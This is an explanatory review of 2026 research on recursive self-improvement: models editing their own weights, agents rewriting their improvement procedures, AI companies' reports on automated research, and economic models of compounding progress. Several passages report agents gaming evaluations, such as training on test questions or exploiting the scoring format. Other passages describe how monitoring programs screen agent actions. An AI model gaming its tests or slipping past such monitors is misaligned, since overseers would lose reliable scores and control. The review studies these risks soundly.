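The audit supports a warning that a higher score is weak evidence of understanding, since a search can also find a useful edit. It doesn't show that Astra and the 27B model made their edits without understanding, because it was exploratory and tested reading without tools, whereas those models could run code and check their guesses.

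*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested these skills on 42 tasks, using networks with about 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Frontier agents could read small networks and write working control programs as weights without running them. They could not yet repair language models, compress them without data, or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall. GPT-6.1 Sol attempted 38 of the tasks and scored 0.568 on them, compared with 0.546 for Opus on the same tasks.

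The failure to repair language models seems to conflict with Astra's success. Astra may have succeeded because endless repetition is unusually easy to fix, since one small change can correct many answers.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also reports that frontier models can turn programs into weights and read a network's input layers. It found that models could write a game strategy as ordinary code before they could write it as weights. Turning a known procedure into weights thus seems to be a separate skill from working out the procedure.

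### When the edited model makes the next edit

The experiments differ in what does the editing and in whether an edited model ever gets to edit.

| Experiment | Editor | Edited network | What makes the next edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.5-0.8B | GPT-6 Astra |
| Fan and colleagues, own weights | Original 27B model | A copy of itself | Original 27B model |
| Fan and colleagues, repair | Undamaged 27B model | A damaged copy | Undamaged 27B model |
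| Ling and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B | A copy of itself | The edited model |

Only the last arrangement lets a change to the weights affect the next change. Ling and colleagues used the same small model that Astra had edited. The model receives a list of 318 tables of its own weights, picks one or two, reads some of their values and proposes a simple edit, such as multiplying a block of weights by a number. A fixed program tests the edit on two batches of practice problems. It keeps the edit if the model gets enough additional answers right and does no worse on either batch. The edited model then answers the next questions and proposes the next edit.

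The best model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 11.8% to 62.2%. Another model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.0% to 32.2%. These were the best of many runs. In runs that Ling and colleagues had picked before the search, the average gains were 24.7 percentage points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

A 0.8B model can improve its own weights if a program ensures that the model's edits have the right format, tests them and decides which to keep. These results qualify the claim that only a large model can improve its own weights. The program does the parts of the job that the smaller models in Fan and colleagues' study failed at.

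The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. When the list of tables started with the first layer, 62% of its valid edits were to that layer, compared with 2.9% when the list was in random order. One of its explanations for an edit read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11." Its most successful edit to the original model multiplied one set of weights by −1.979, a number it had just read. It explained that it was undoing a multiplication by that number, but that would have required dividing by it.

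Ling and colleagues therefore replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. Under the same conditions, random search did as well as self-editing on GSM8K, with a best score of 32.8% compared with 31.9% for self-editing. Self-editing did somewhat better on MATH-500, where it reached 17.3%. Random search found no improvement on that test until it had about 70% more attempts, and then reached 13.6%.

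Some edits built on earlier ones. Ling and colleagues took the best models from one set of runs and continued editing them under different conditions, with larger test batches and the list in layer order. This produced the 62.2% score on GSM8K, but runs that started from the original model under the same conditions reached 61.0%, so the earlier edits may have contributed little. The evidence that earlier edits helped is stronger on MATH-500, where continued runs reached 32.2% and fresh runs reached 24.7%. Typical continued runs made little further progress.

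For accumulated edits to count as recursive self-improvement, the edited model must also be a better editor. To test this, Ling and colleagues ran a version in which the original model proposed every edit and only the model that answered the questions changed. On average, this version did about as well as the one in which the editor changed too.

A model that mostly copies numbers from its input may have so little skill at editing weights that raising its mathematics score would not improve that skill. The same comparison would be better done with the 27B model, which measured its activations and learned from failed tests during a session. The first step, which Fan and colleagues suggest, is to let an edited model run the next session on itself.

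## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure

An agent can change how it finds improvements without changing its language model's weights. The model computes the same function as before, but the scaffold determines what text goes into it, how often it runs and what happens to its answers.

Suppose an agent improves programs by asking a model for one change and installing it, and 20% of the suggestions are useful. A rewritten scaffold could ask for five suggestions, test each one and install the best. If the suggestions are independent and the tests reliable, the agent would then find a useful change 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The scaffold is ordinary code, so the agent can make this change itself and then use the new procedure to find further changes to the scaffold. But the new procedure also calls the model five times as often, so some of its advantage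 comes from extra computation.

### What each design can edit

Tan and colleagues describe STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer, 2023) as improving the program that improves programs. An improver takes in a program and returns a better one, and because it is also a program, it can work on itself. The later Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM, 2025) rewrite their own code and rely on test results instead of the proof that the original Gödel machine required.

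The DGM also keeps an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from later in 2025, changes how the search picks a version to build on. It uses the performance of an agent's descendants as a guide, according to *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Suppose agent A scores 40% and its descendants average 35%, while agent B scores 30% and its descendants average 45%. Selecting only by an agent's own score would favor A, but B seems to be the better one to build on.

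Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that the DGM and its derivatives still rely on a fixed, human-written part of the improvement procedure. Their design makes that part editable. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who proposed the introspection threshold.)

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM starts with a single coding agent in its archive. Each cycle begins by choosing a parent at random, with odds that favour high scores and few existing children. Zhang and colleagues use a similar rule, in which an agent's weight is

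1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children the agent has. Suppose the archive holds three agents that score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so m is 0.3. If the best agent has three children and the others have none, the weights are 0.18, 0.50 and 0.27. The best agent has only a 19% chance of being the next parent, while the worst has 28%. The rule spreads the search to agents with fewer children.

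Next, a language model follows a fixed prompt to decide what to change. It receives the parent's code, a log of the parent's attempt at one task, the official tests for that task and the results. It writes a plan for one general improvement, phrased as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the plan on a copy of its own code, and the edited copy is its child.

The child agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and if it solves more than 40% of them, it attempts 50 more. Any child that still runs enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a later change may build on it.

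Over 80 iterations, the DGM's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 training tasks. It rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot set of programming exercises, most of which were not used in the search.

The agent that solves the tasks also edits its own code, so getting better at programming should plausibly make it better at improving itself. A Polyglot score does not directly measure how well it improves itself. The argument also depends on the tasks being programming tasks, since, as Zhang and colleagues note, an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at modifying its own code.

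### Making the improvement procedure editable

A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which carries out tasks, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent is very simple, with an instruction to modify any part of the codebase, a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The archive works as it does in the DGM.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 iterations. This 18.3-point gain is close to the DGM's gain of 16.5 points, so letting agents edit their improvement procedure brought no clear advantage in programming.

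Zhang and colleagues then ran 100 iterations on two other tasks together. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes a reward function that a simulated four-legged robot uses to learn a movement. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
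| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the first meta agent making every change | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| DGM as designed for programming | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with its fixed prompt rewritten by people for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Guessing would get about half the paper-review answers right, but the starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. An agent could therefore go from 0 to 49% without learning anything about judging papers, and only the rest of the rise to 71% required any judgment.

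Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained improvement needs both self-modification and the archive, but their results support a narrower claim. A median of zero means that at least three of the five runs never produced a usable reviewer, so the comparisons mostly show which searches got past the format problem. The version without an archive was also at a severe disadvantage, because each new agent replaced its parent even when it was worse. A fairer test of the archive would compare it with a search that keeps only the best agent so far.

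Hyperagents did significantly better than the DGM designed for programming, but their lead over the DGM that people had adapted to these tasks was not significant. They seem to have replaced the human work of adapting the procedure, but did not clearly improve on that work.

### Giving both improvers the same new task

An agent can raise its task scores without changing its improvement procedure, so testing a revised procedure requires comparing it directly with the original. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a suitable standard for this comparison. Both procedures must start from the same system and experience, with the same budget, and the new one must produce better systems across tasks. They found few works that update the procedure at all, and fewer that show the new one is better by this standard.

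Zhang and colleagues ran a test close to this standard. They gave meta agents from the paper review and robot reward runs a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 iterations to improve a task agent and could not change itself during the test. The table shows the median gain in accuracy on held-out problems, depending on which parts came from the earlier runs.

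| | Original task agent | Task agent from earlier runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original meta agent | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent from earlier runs | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the improvement procedure itself had got better, and the improvement carried over to a different task. Meta agents from the DGM runs that people had adapted to the earlier tasks had a median gain of zero on the same problems.

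The format problem inflates this result too, because the original task agent again started at zero. But random guessing among the four possible grades would score about 25%, and a grader designed by human experts scored 67%, so the revised meta agent did much more than correct the format. The larger weakness is that the two meta agents may not have used equal compute. Both had 50 iterations, but a revised agent may call the model more often in each one. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison at equal compute to future work.

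The revised meta agents had added tools to track their own changes. One stored each version's scores and calculated whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. Another kept written notes. In one run, the notes recorded that version 55 was 63% accurate at paper review but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced at 61%, and that version 66 had fallen to 52% because it accepted 94% of papers. The agent attributed the drop to an overcorrection and wrote explicit criteria for rejection. This looks like reflexive change in Koch's sense, since a record of how earlier changes turned out helped to cause the next one. Zhang and colleagues credit such tools with the gains on the new task, but they base this on reading the code rather than on repeating the test without the tools.

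The advantage also shrank when the original agent had time to catch up. In a longer experiment, all the meta agents could keep modifying themselves while they worked on mathematics grading. After 200 iterations, runs that began with the original agent scored 0.61 and runs that began with a revised one scored 0.64, but the difference was not significant. Earlier experience gave the system a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the final score.

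The transfer test meets one of Luo and colleagues' conditions for recursion, that knowledge from earlier repairs improves later ones. Their stricter condition is that the improved improver also produces a better successor to itself. The test could not show this because it kept each meta agent fixed.

### Rewriting the improver in MetaRSI

Tan and colleagues compared two improvers under a more tightly controlled budget. Their system, MetaRSI, can write training data, edit the scaffold and fine-tune the model, and a scheduler decides what to do next. The scheduler can also trigger rewrites of the instructions for each activity. After each round, another agent, which itself does not change, revises the scheduler's instructions. In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B filled all these roles and was also the model being improved.

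In the first term, MetaRSI raised the average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points. Running the same three activities in an order fixed by people raised it by 7.3 points. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the improved system and had the original improver work on one and the revised improver on the other, with the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2.

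This is good evidence that the revised improver was better at this particular job. Both copies started out identical, and the budget covered tokens, GPU time and tests, although the resources used to revise the improver were counted separately. But the benchmarks were the same four as in the first term, so the revision may have tailored the improver to them. The hyperagent test is convincing on this point because it used a new task, but it lacked MetaRSI's control over compute.

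The differences also amount to only a few problems. The largest was 3.3 points on a set of 60 mathematics problems, which is equivalent to two problems, although each figure is an average over five runs.

### Higher scores without better work

When a search keeps the highest-scoring of many agents, that agent's score will overestimate its ability. Suppose 80 agents would each solve 30% of tasks in the long run. On a set of 50 tasks, each would solve about 15 on average, but the luckiest of the 80 would typically solve about 23. Its score of 46% would make it look 16 points better than it is.

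Something similar probably happened with the DGM. Its starting scores on the training tasks and the full benchmark were almost the same, but it gained 24 points on the training tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark. Some of its changes may also have helped only on the training tasks. To prevent this, the DGM's fixed prompt calls for improvements that are not specific to any one problem.

For paper review and mathematics grading, Zhang and colleagues used separate problems to choose parents and kept the final test problems from the agents. For the robot, they also changed the goal. Agents wrote rewards for walking forward during the search, but in the final test they had to write rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. A reward that worked only for walking would not have made the robot jump, which is the better way to gain height. Hyperagents almost always produced rewards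 that led to jumping, whereas the manually adapted DGM often produced rewards that made the robot just stand tall.

The size of even a real gain can depend on the measure. Starting from the expert-designed mathematics grader, a hyperagent produced a version that matched the human grade on 60.1% of solutions, up from 56.1%. The average size of its errors hardly changed, from 0.178 to 0.175. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions, but it gave full marks to fewer of the correct ones.

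Agents can also cheat outright. Some in PostTrainBench trained on the test questions. The risk is more serious when agents can modify themselves, because an agent that can edit its scoring code can make the test easier. Tan and colleagues therefore put MetaRSI's final tests, cost records and rule for accepting a new version out of reach of every agent. Hyperagents cannot edit their evaluator either. These barriers protect the score from tampering, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still find ways to exploit the training tasks.

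### Do the gains continue?

So far, agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure have leveled off. Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations. In MetaRSI, the gain per term with the original improver fell from 4.9 points in the second term to 0.7 in the fifth. When the improver was continually revised, the gain fell from 7.2 to 1.4 over the same terms. The revised improvers were ahead in every term, and their total lead grew to 5.5 points. Revising the improver therefore delayed and raised the plateau, but did not make progress accelerate.

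Gains may have slowed partly because scores were approaching the benchmarks' maximum. Tan and colleagues had six leading models rewrite their own scaffolds for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The models' average score rose by 7.3, 2.8 and then 1.2 points over three terms, reaching 91.3%. That explanation is less convincing for Qwen, whose gains had nearly stopped at an average of only about 66% across the four benchmarks.

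Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible for the plateau. They also let agents edit another part of the search, the rule for choosing parents. Agents that started with random choice soon wrote versions of a standard method that gives a bonus to options with few trials. The average score over paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. None of these differences was significant, so there is no evidence yet that letting agents edit this rule would raise the plateau.

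Tan and colleagues favour another explanation, that such a system can only rearrange and strengthen abilities its model already has. On this view, anything new must come from outside, such as from a document, an experiment or a test result. This fits the falling gains, but it is hard to refute if test results count as outside information, because all these systems use them.

A stronger model can matter more than a better scaffold. One term of self-modification raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 66.3% to 75.5% on Terminal-Bench, while Claude Opus 5 scored 84.5% before any self-modification. To find out what causes the plateau, researchers could make two copies of a system that has stopped improving, then replace only the model in one and only the tasks in the other. If only the copy with the new model started improving again, the limit would be the original model's weights, which most of these agents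 cannot change.

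## What AI companies report, and what it implies for recursive self-improvement

AI companies train new weights for each new model, and they now use existing models to do much of the work.

This is different from a model controlling its own learning. When Claude writes code for training its successor, the training changes the successor's weights, not Claude's. Similarly, a network with w = 2 might help train a second network to reach 4, and the second might help train a third to reach 4.9. The series improves even though no network changes itself. The system that learns is the company, with its staff, models and computers.

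Companies also define recursive self-improvement differently. The Associated Press reports that some use the term for any use of AI that helps improve models, and others only for a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, which fits the broader definition. The leading companies say they have not achieved a fully autonomous process. Elon Musk said that each of xAI's Grok models is built by the one before, but that the process was not yet fully automated.

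### Code, and the time it saves

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

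Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Even a real eightfold gain in coding would not make research eight times as fast. If coding takes 40 hours of a 100-hour project, doing it eight times as fast saves 35 hours, which makes the whole project only about 1.5 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it because Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

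In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and pointed out that people find it hard to estimate such gains accurately. This difficulty probably affects the March poll too.

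### Faster training code

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

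The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against expecting anything similar in real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. But if the correctness checks work, the faster code carries out essentially the same training in less time. Claude has become much better at making a learning procedure run faster, which is useful for research but doesn't require improving the procedure itself.

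In 2025, AlphaEvolve did this kind of work on a real training system. This Google DeepMind coding agent improves algorithms, including, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, those that train the models it runs on. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures are consistent if the calculation took up about 5% of training time. In that case, even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only 5%, so speeding up the same calculation cannot keep producing such gains. A 1% saving is still valuable when training is this expensive, and an AI system did help to train its own successors.

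### Choosing what to try

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can run a research project. Agents had to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The lowest reference score was the weak model's own, and the highest was the strong model's after training on correct answers. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between these scores, while the agents closed 97%. If the scores had been 60% and 80%, for example, the researchers would have reached about 65% and the agents about 79%.

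The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Anthropic also tested smaller decisions, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 better in 51% of cases and the one from Mythos Preview better in 64%.

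These were all moments when a person had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment overall. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that takes over a project would face both kinds of moment without knowing which is which.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

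In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used in the estimate, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3, it does large portions of the task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at AL5 it works without human involvement. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" a task at AL4.

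By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains where these figures come from. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels for how much AI had done. Its ratings may be accurate, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks this kind of self-assessment as the weakest signal.

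The index also measures who does the work, not its speed or quality. If Claude takes over a task and needs as much time as the person did, the index goes up but research doesn't speed up.

Supervision has also become largely automatic. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August, and a monitoring program checked each action before it took effect. The program blocked about one in 47,000 decisions, or roughly 20,000 that month. Another program reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50, according to Mint. "Under human supervision" can therefore mean that a person sees an action only if several programs have flagged it.

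### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

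In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. The ratio had been below one until June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An eight-hour attempt adds one agent-workday to the total whether or not it succeeds.

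OpenAI reports that agents have become more successful, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Researchers also ran more experiments each than ever before, but they had more computing power too, so the agents may account for only part of the increase. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

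| Company measurement | Who set the goal | Who or what did the judging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of new code | Engineers | Engineers and an automated Claude reviewer |
| Speed of training code | Anthropic | A timer and fixed correctness checks |
| Research project on weak supervisors | Researchers | Scoring rules written by people |
| Next step in a research session | Researchers | A Claude that saw how the session ended |
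| R&D Automation Index | Staff | A Claude that rated the level of automation |
| Success of OpenAI's agents | Researchers | An AI classifier |

People set the goal in every row, which agrees with an outside assessment by the research organisation RAND. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in October that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting on how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas. That figure would be more informative than the share of code written by AI, because AI can write all of a company's code even when employees supply all the ideas.

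*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that existing evidence is too weak to forecast where automated research is heading. It may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

### When improvement compounds

Suppose the first round of AI-assisted research adds 10 units of capability, and each later round adds q times as much as the one before. If q is 0.5, the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20. If q is 0.9, it approaches 100. In general, when q is below 1, the total approaches

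10 / (1 − q)

If q is 1.1, the total grows without limit, passing 150 after 10 rounds and 11,000 after 50, unless the process runs short of something it needs.

These cases look alike at first. After three rounds, the total is 27.1 if q is 0.9 and 33.1 if q is 1.1. A company with a few generations of AI-assisted models and an imprecise measure of capability could easily mistake one for the other. The value of q can also change. In MetaRSI, the gains from the continually revised improver shrank, which corresponds to an average q of about 0.58. The value could differ for a company that keeps setting its models harder tasks.

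*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition. AI progress must be able to speed up in percentage terms while staff, computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. Suppose capability stands at 100 and grows by 10 a year. When it reaches 200, it must grow by more than 20 a year to meet the condition. A yearly gain of 15 would be larger than before, but growth would have slowed from 10% to 7.5%. By this standard, q = 1.1 isn't enough if every round takes the same time, because growth settles at 10% per round. Growth would accelerate only if q kept rising or the rounds got shorter.

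Their model follows improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model needs less computing to reach a given level of capability. A more efficient algorithm affects later discoveries in two ways. It may leave harder or easier discoveries to be made, and it makes models more capable, so that they can help more with research. For example, suppose that 1% more efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4%. It also raises capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by another 0.25%. The total effect is

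0.4 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.9

The rate of discovery rises by less than efficiency does, so percentage growth slows. If models become more useful to researchers and the 0.25 rises to 0.35, the total becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates by itself.

### A first estimate

Cunningham and colleagues then put rough real-world figures into their model. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to this score. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points therefore have to multiply research effort by about 2.7, or roughly 15% per point.

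The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for experienced programmers. If Anthropic's researchers have since become four times as productive, as they estimated, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. At 15% per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

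The conclusion that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself depends heavily on uncertain figures. Published estimates of yearly progress in algorithms range from 1.5 times, for small models, to 10 times. If the higher estimate is right and research effort still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But the fourfold gain is probably too high. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points is only about 4% per point, below either threshold.

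An average over 16 points also hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each point has been rising. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Whether AI research becomes fully automated is a separate question from whether it accelerates. Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That could happen without acceleration, for instance if the system costs as much as the researchers it replaces and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Research could also accelerate while people still do an essential part of it, as long as they don't limit its pace.

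### What could slow the loop down

Research usually gets harder as a field advances. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more researchers. Some of the easiest things for AI to improve also have limited room for improvement. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

A rapid gain can end suddenly if AI speeds up only part of training. Suppose training has two stages that take 50 hours each, and AI improves only the second. Making that stage twice as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, but making it a thousand times as fast still leaves about 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, and expect AI to help some parts of model training more than others.

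Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. By one estimate, 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and experiments used the rest. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research organisation Forethought, told Transformer that perhaps a few dozen top human researchers drive the biggest innovations, while a company with AI of the same ability could run thousands or millions of copies. Those copies would have to share chips with their experiments. A central question for this argument is whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

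OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that chips are scarce. New security rules restricted work on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, and in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing allotted to that class of models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly allotted more to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so they evidently already had other uses for the chips.

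A better algorithm may also work only at a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the amount of computing used for training, multiplied by the smaller of that amount and the algorithm's quality. With 100 units of computing, raising the quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. If real progress works even partly like this, the benefits of a burst of AI-made discoveries would have to wait for new data centres.

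Experiments also take time. If a training run takes 30 days and people need another 30 days to plan the next one, a system that plans instantly only doubles the pace. It could learn to get the same information from shorter runs, but working out how is itself a research problem. Peter Bentley objects that a self-improving system must also improve its hardware and test itself in the real world. His objection is strongest here, because faster software does not speed up factories or field tests.

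Finally, a person or a system has to recognise whether a change is an improvement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which have economic value. A self-improvement loop that relies on fast, automatic tests could accelerate in programming and mathematics while other abilities improved slowly. The company's benchmark scores would then rise very rapidly, but its customers would hardly notice a difference.

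Better models, however, earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for more chips and data, which make better models. This loop already operates at AI companies, and if it became strong enough, it could keep AI progress accelerating without better algorithms. It depends on investors, power supplies and permission to build. Protests and other local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

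### Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. In the example with q = 0.5, each system produces a better one without end, yet the total never exceeds 20. Good's conclusion also requires each improvement to make the next one easier by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

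Yudkowsky argued that human knowledge and tools have improved enormously, while the brains that produce them have stayed much the same for tens of thousands of years. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking could also improve the intelligence that produces knowledge and tools. He expected such an AI either to quickly run out of improvements or to quickly get far ahead of everyone else, because steady growth would require the returns from self-improvement to diminish at just the right rate.

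Cunningham and colleagues' model supports only part of this. Exactly exponential growth does require a coincidence, since the total effect must equal 1. But at any value below 1, capability can keep growing without exploding or quickly halting. Its percentage growth slows, as when a system at 200 gains 15 a year.

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on a shared blog, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people and institutions have always improved their own ability to improve. Writing helped people accumulate knowledge, schools teach students how to learn, and companies use their products to design better products. No person or institution has improved itself without limit or left the rest of the world behind. Hanson attributed most progress to many small innovations from many sources, which others can copy or buy. He saw no reason to expect one AI project to outgrow the whole economy by itself,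 though he did think machine intelligence could make the whole economy grow far faster than it does now.

One reply is that people and institutions could not copy or rewrite their own machinery. A researcher takes decades to educate and cannot copy her brain, while a company can run another copy of a model as soon as it has a spare computer. A better training procedure can benefit every later model, whereas a person who discovers a better way to study has to practise it, and so does everyone they teach. The history of human self-improvement is therefore weak evidence that software's self-improvement is limited.

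The reply explains why software could improve faster, but not why it would find the improvements. Access to its own workings helps a system only if it knows what to change, and finding that out takes experiments, chips and time. Hanson's argument is stronger on this point because companies and economies face the same difficulty.

The progress that companies have reported so far looks more like the process Hanson described. Thousands of people and agents make many small improvements, and Anthropic says that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Several companies are making similar progress. But companies copy their models by the thousand, and those models improve every few months, which no human workforce has ever done. Yudkowsky's argument would become more persuasive if one company's models began producing improvements that competitors with similar resources could not match.

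### Does compounding require access to the learning rule?

Access to the base learning rule is not enough. Engineers have always been able to change gradient descent however they like, but most possible changes make it worse. Large language models that could rewrite weights directly often found no change worth keeping. A system with complete access but no reliable way to find better rules has a q close to zero.

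Recursive self-improvement also doesn't require a system to have access to its own learning process. A company could leave gradient descent unchanged and still build models that are each better at producing the next one, by using them to write training data, speed up code, design chips or earn money for larger computers. Earning money for larger computers wouldn't require improving any algorithm. A single agent could also improve itself recursively by editing only its scaffold, although the agents that have tried this so far have levelled off.

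Access matters most when the learning rule is the bottleneck. In the example of two 50-hour stages, the stage that AI cannot improve might be slow because gradient descent needs many examples. In that case, all other improvements combined could at most halve the total time, and only a better learning rule could reduce it further. Cunningham and colleagues mention that an AI system pursuing higher benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep updating their weights during use. Such a discovery could turn rapid progress on a few easily tested tasks into progress on many others.

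A company could test whether each generation of models is better at improving AI by having two successive models each train a successor from the same starting model with the same resources. This would extend the transfer test for hyperagents to whole models. Anthropic's training-code test already gives successive models the same starting point, but it measures how much they speed up the code, not how good a successor they can train.
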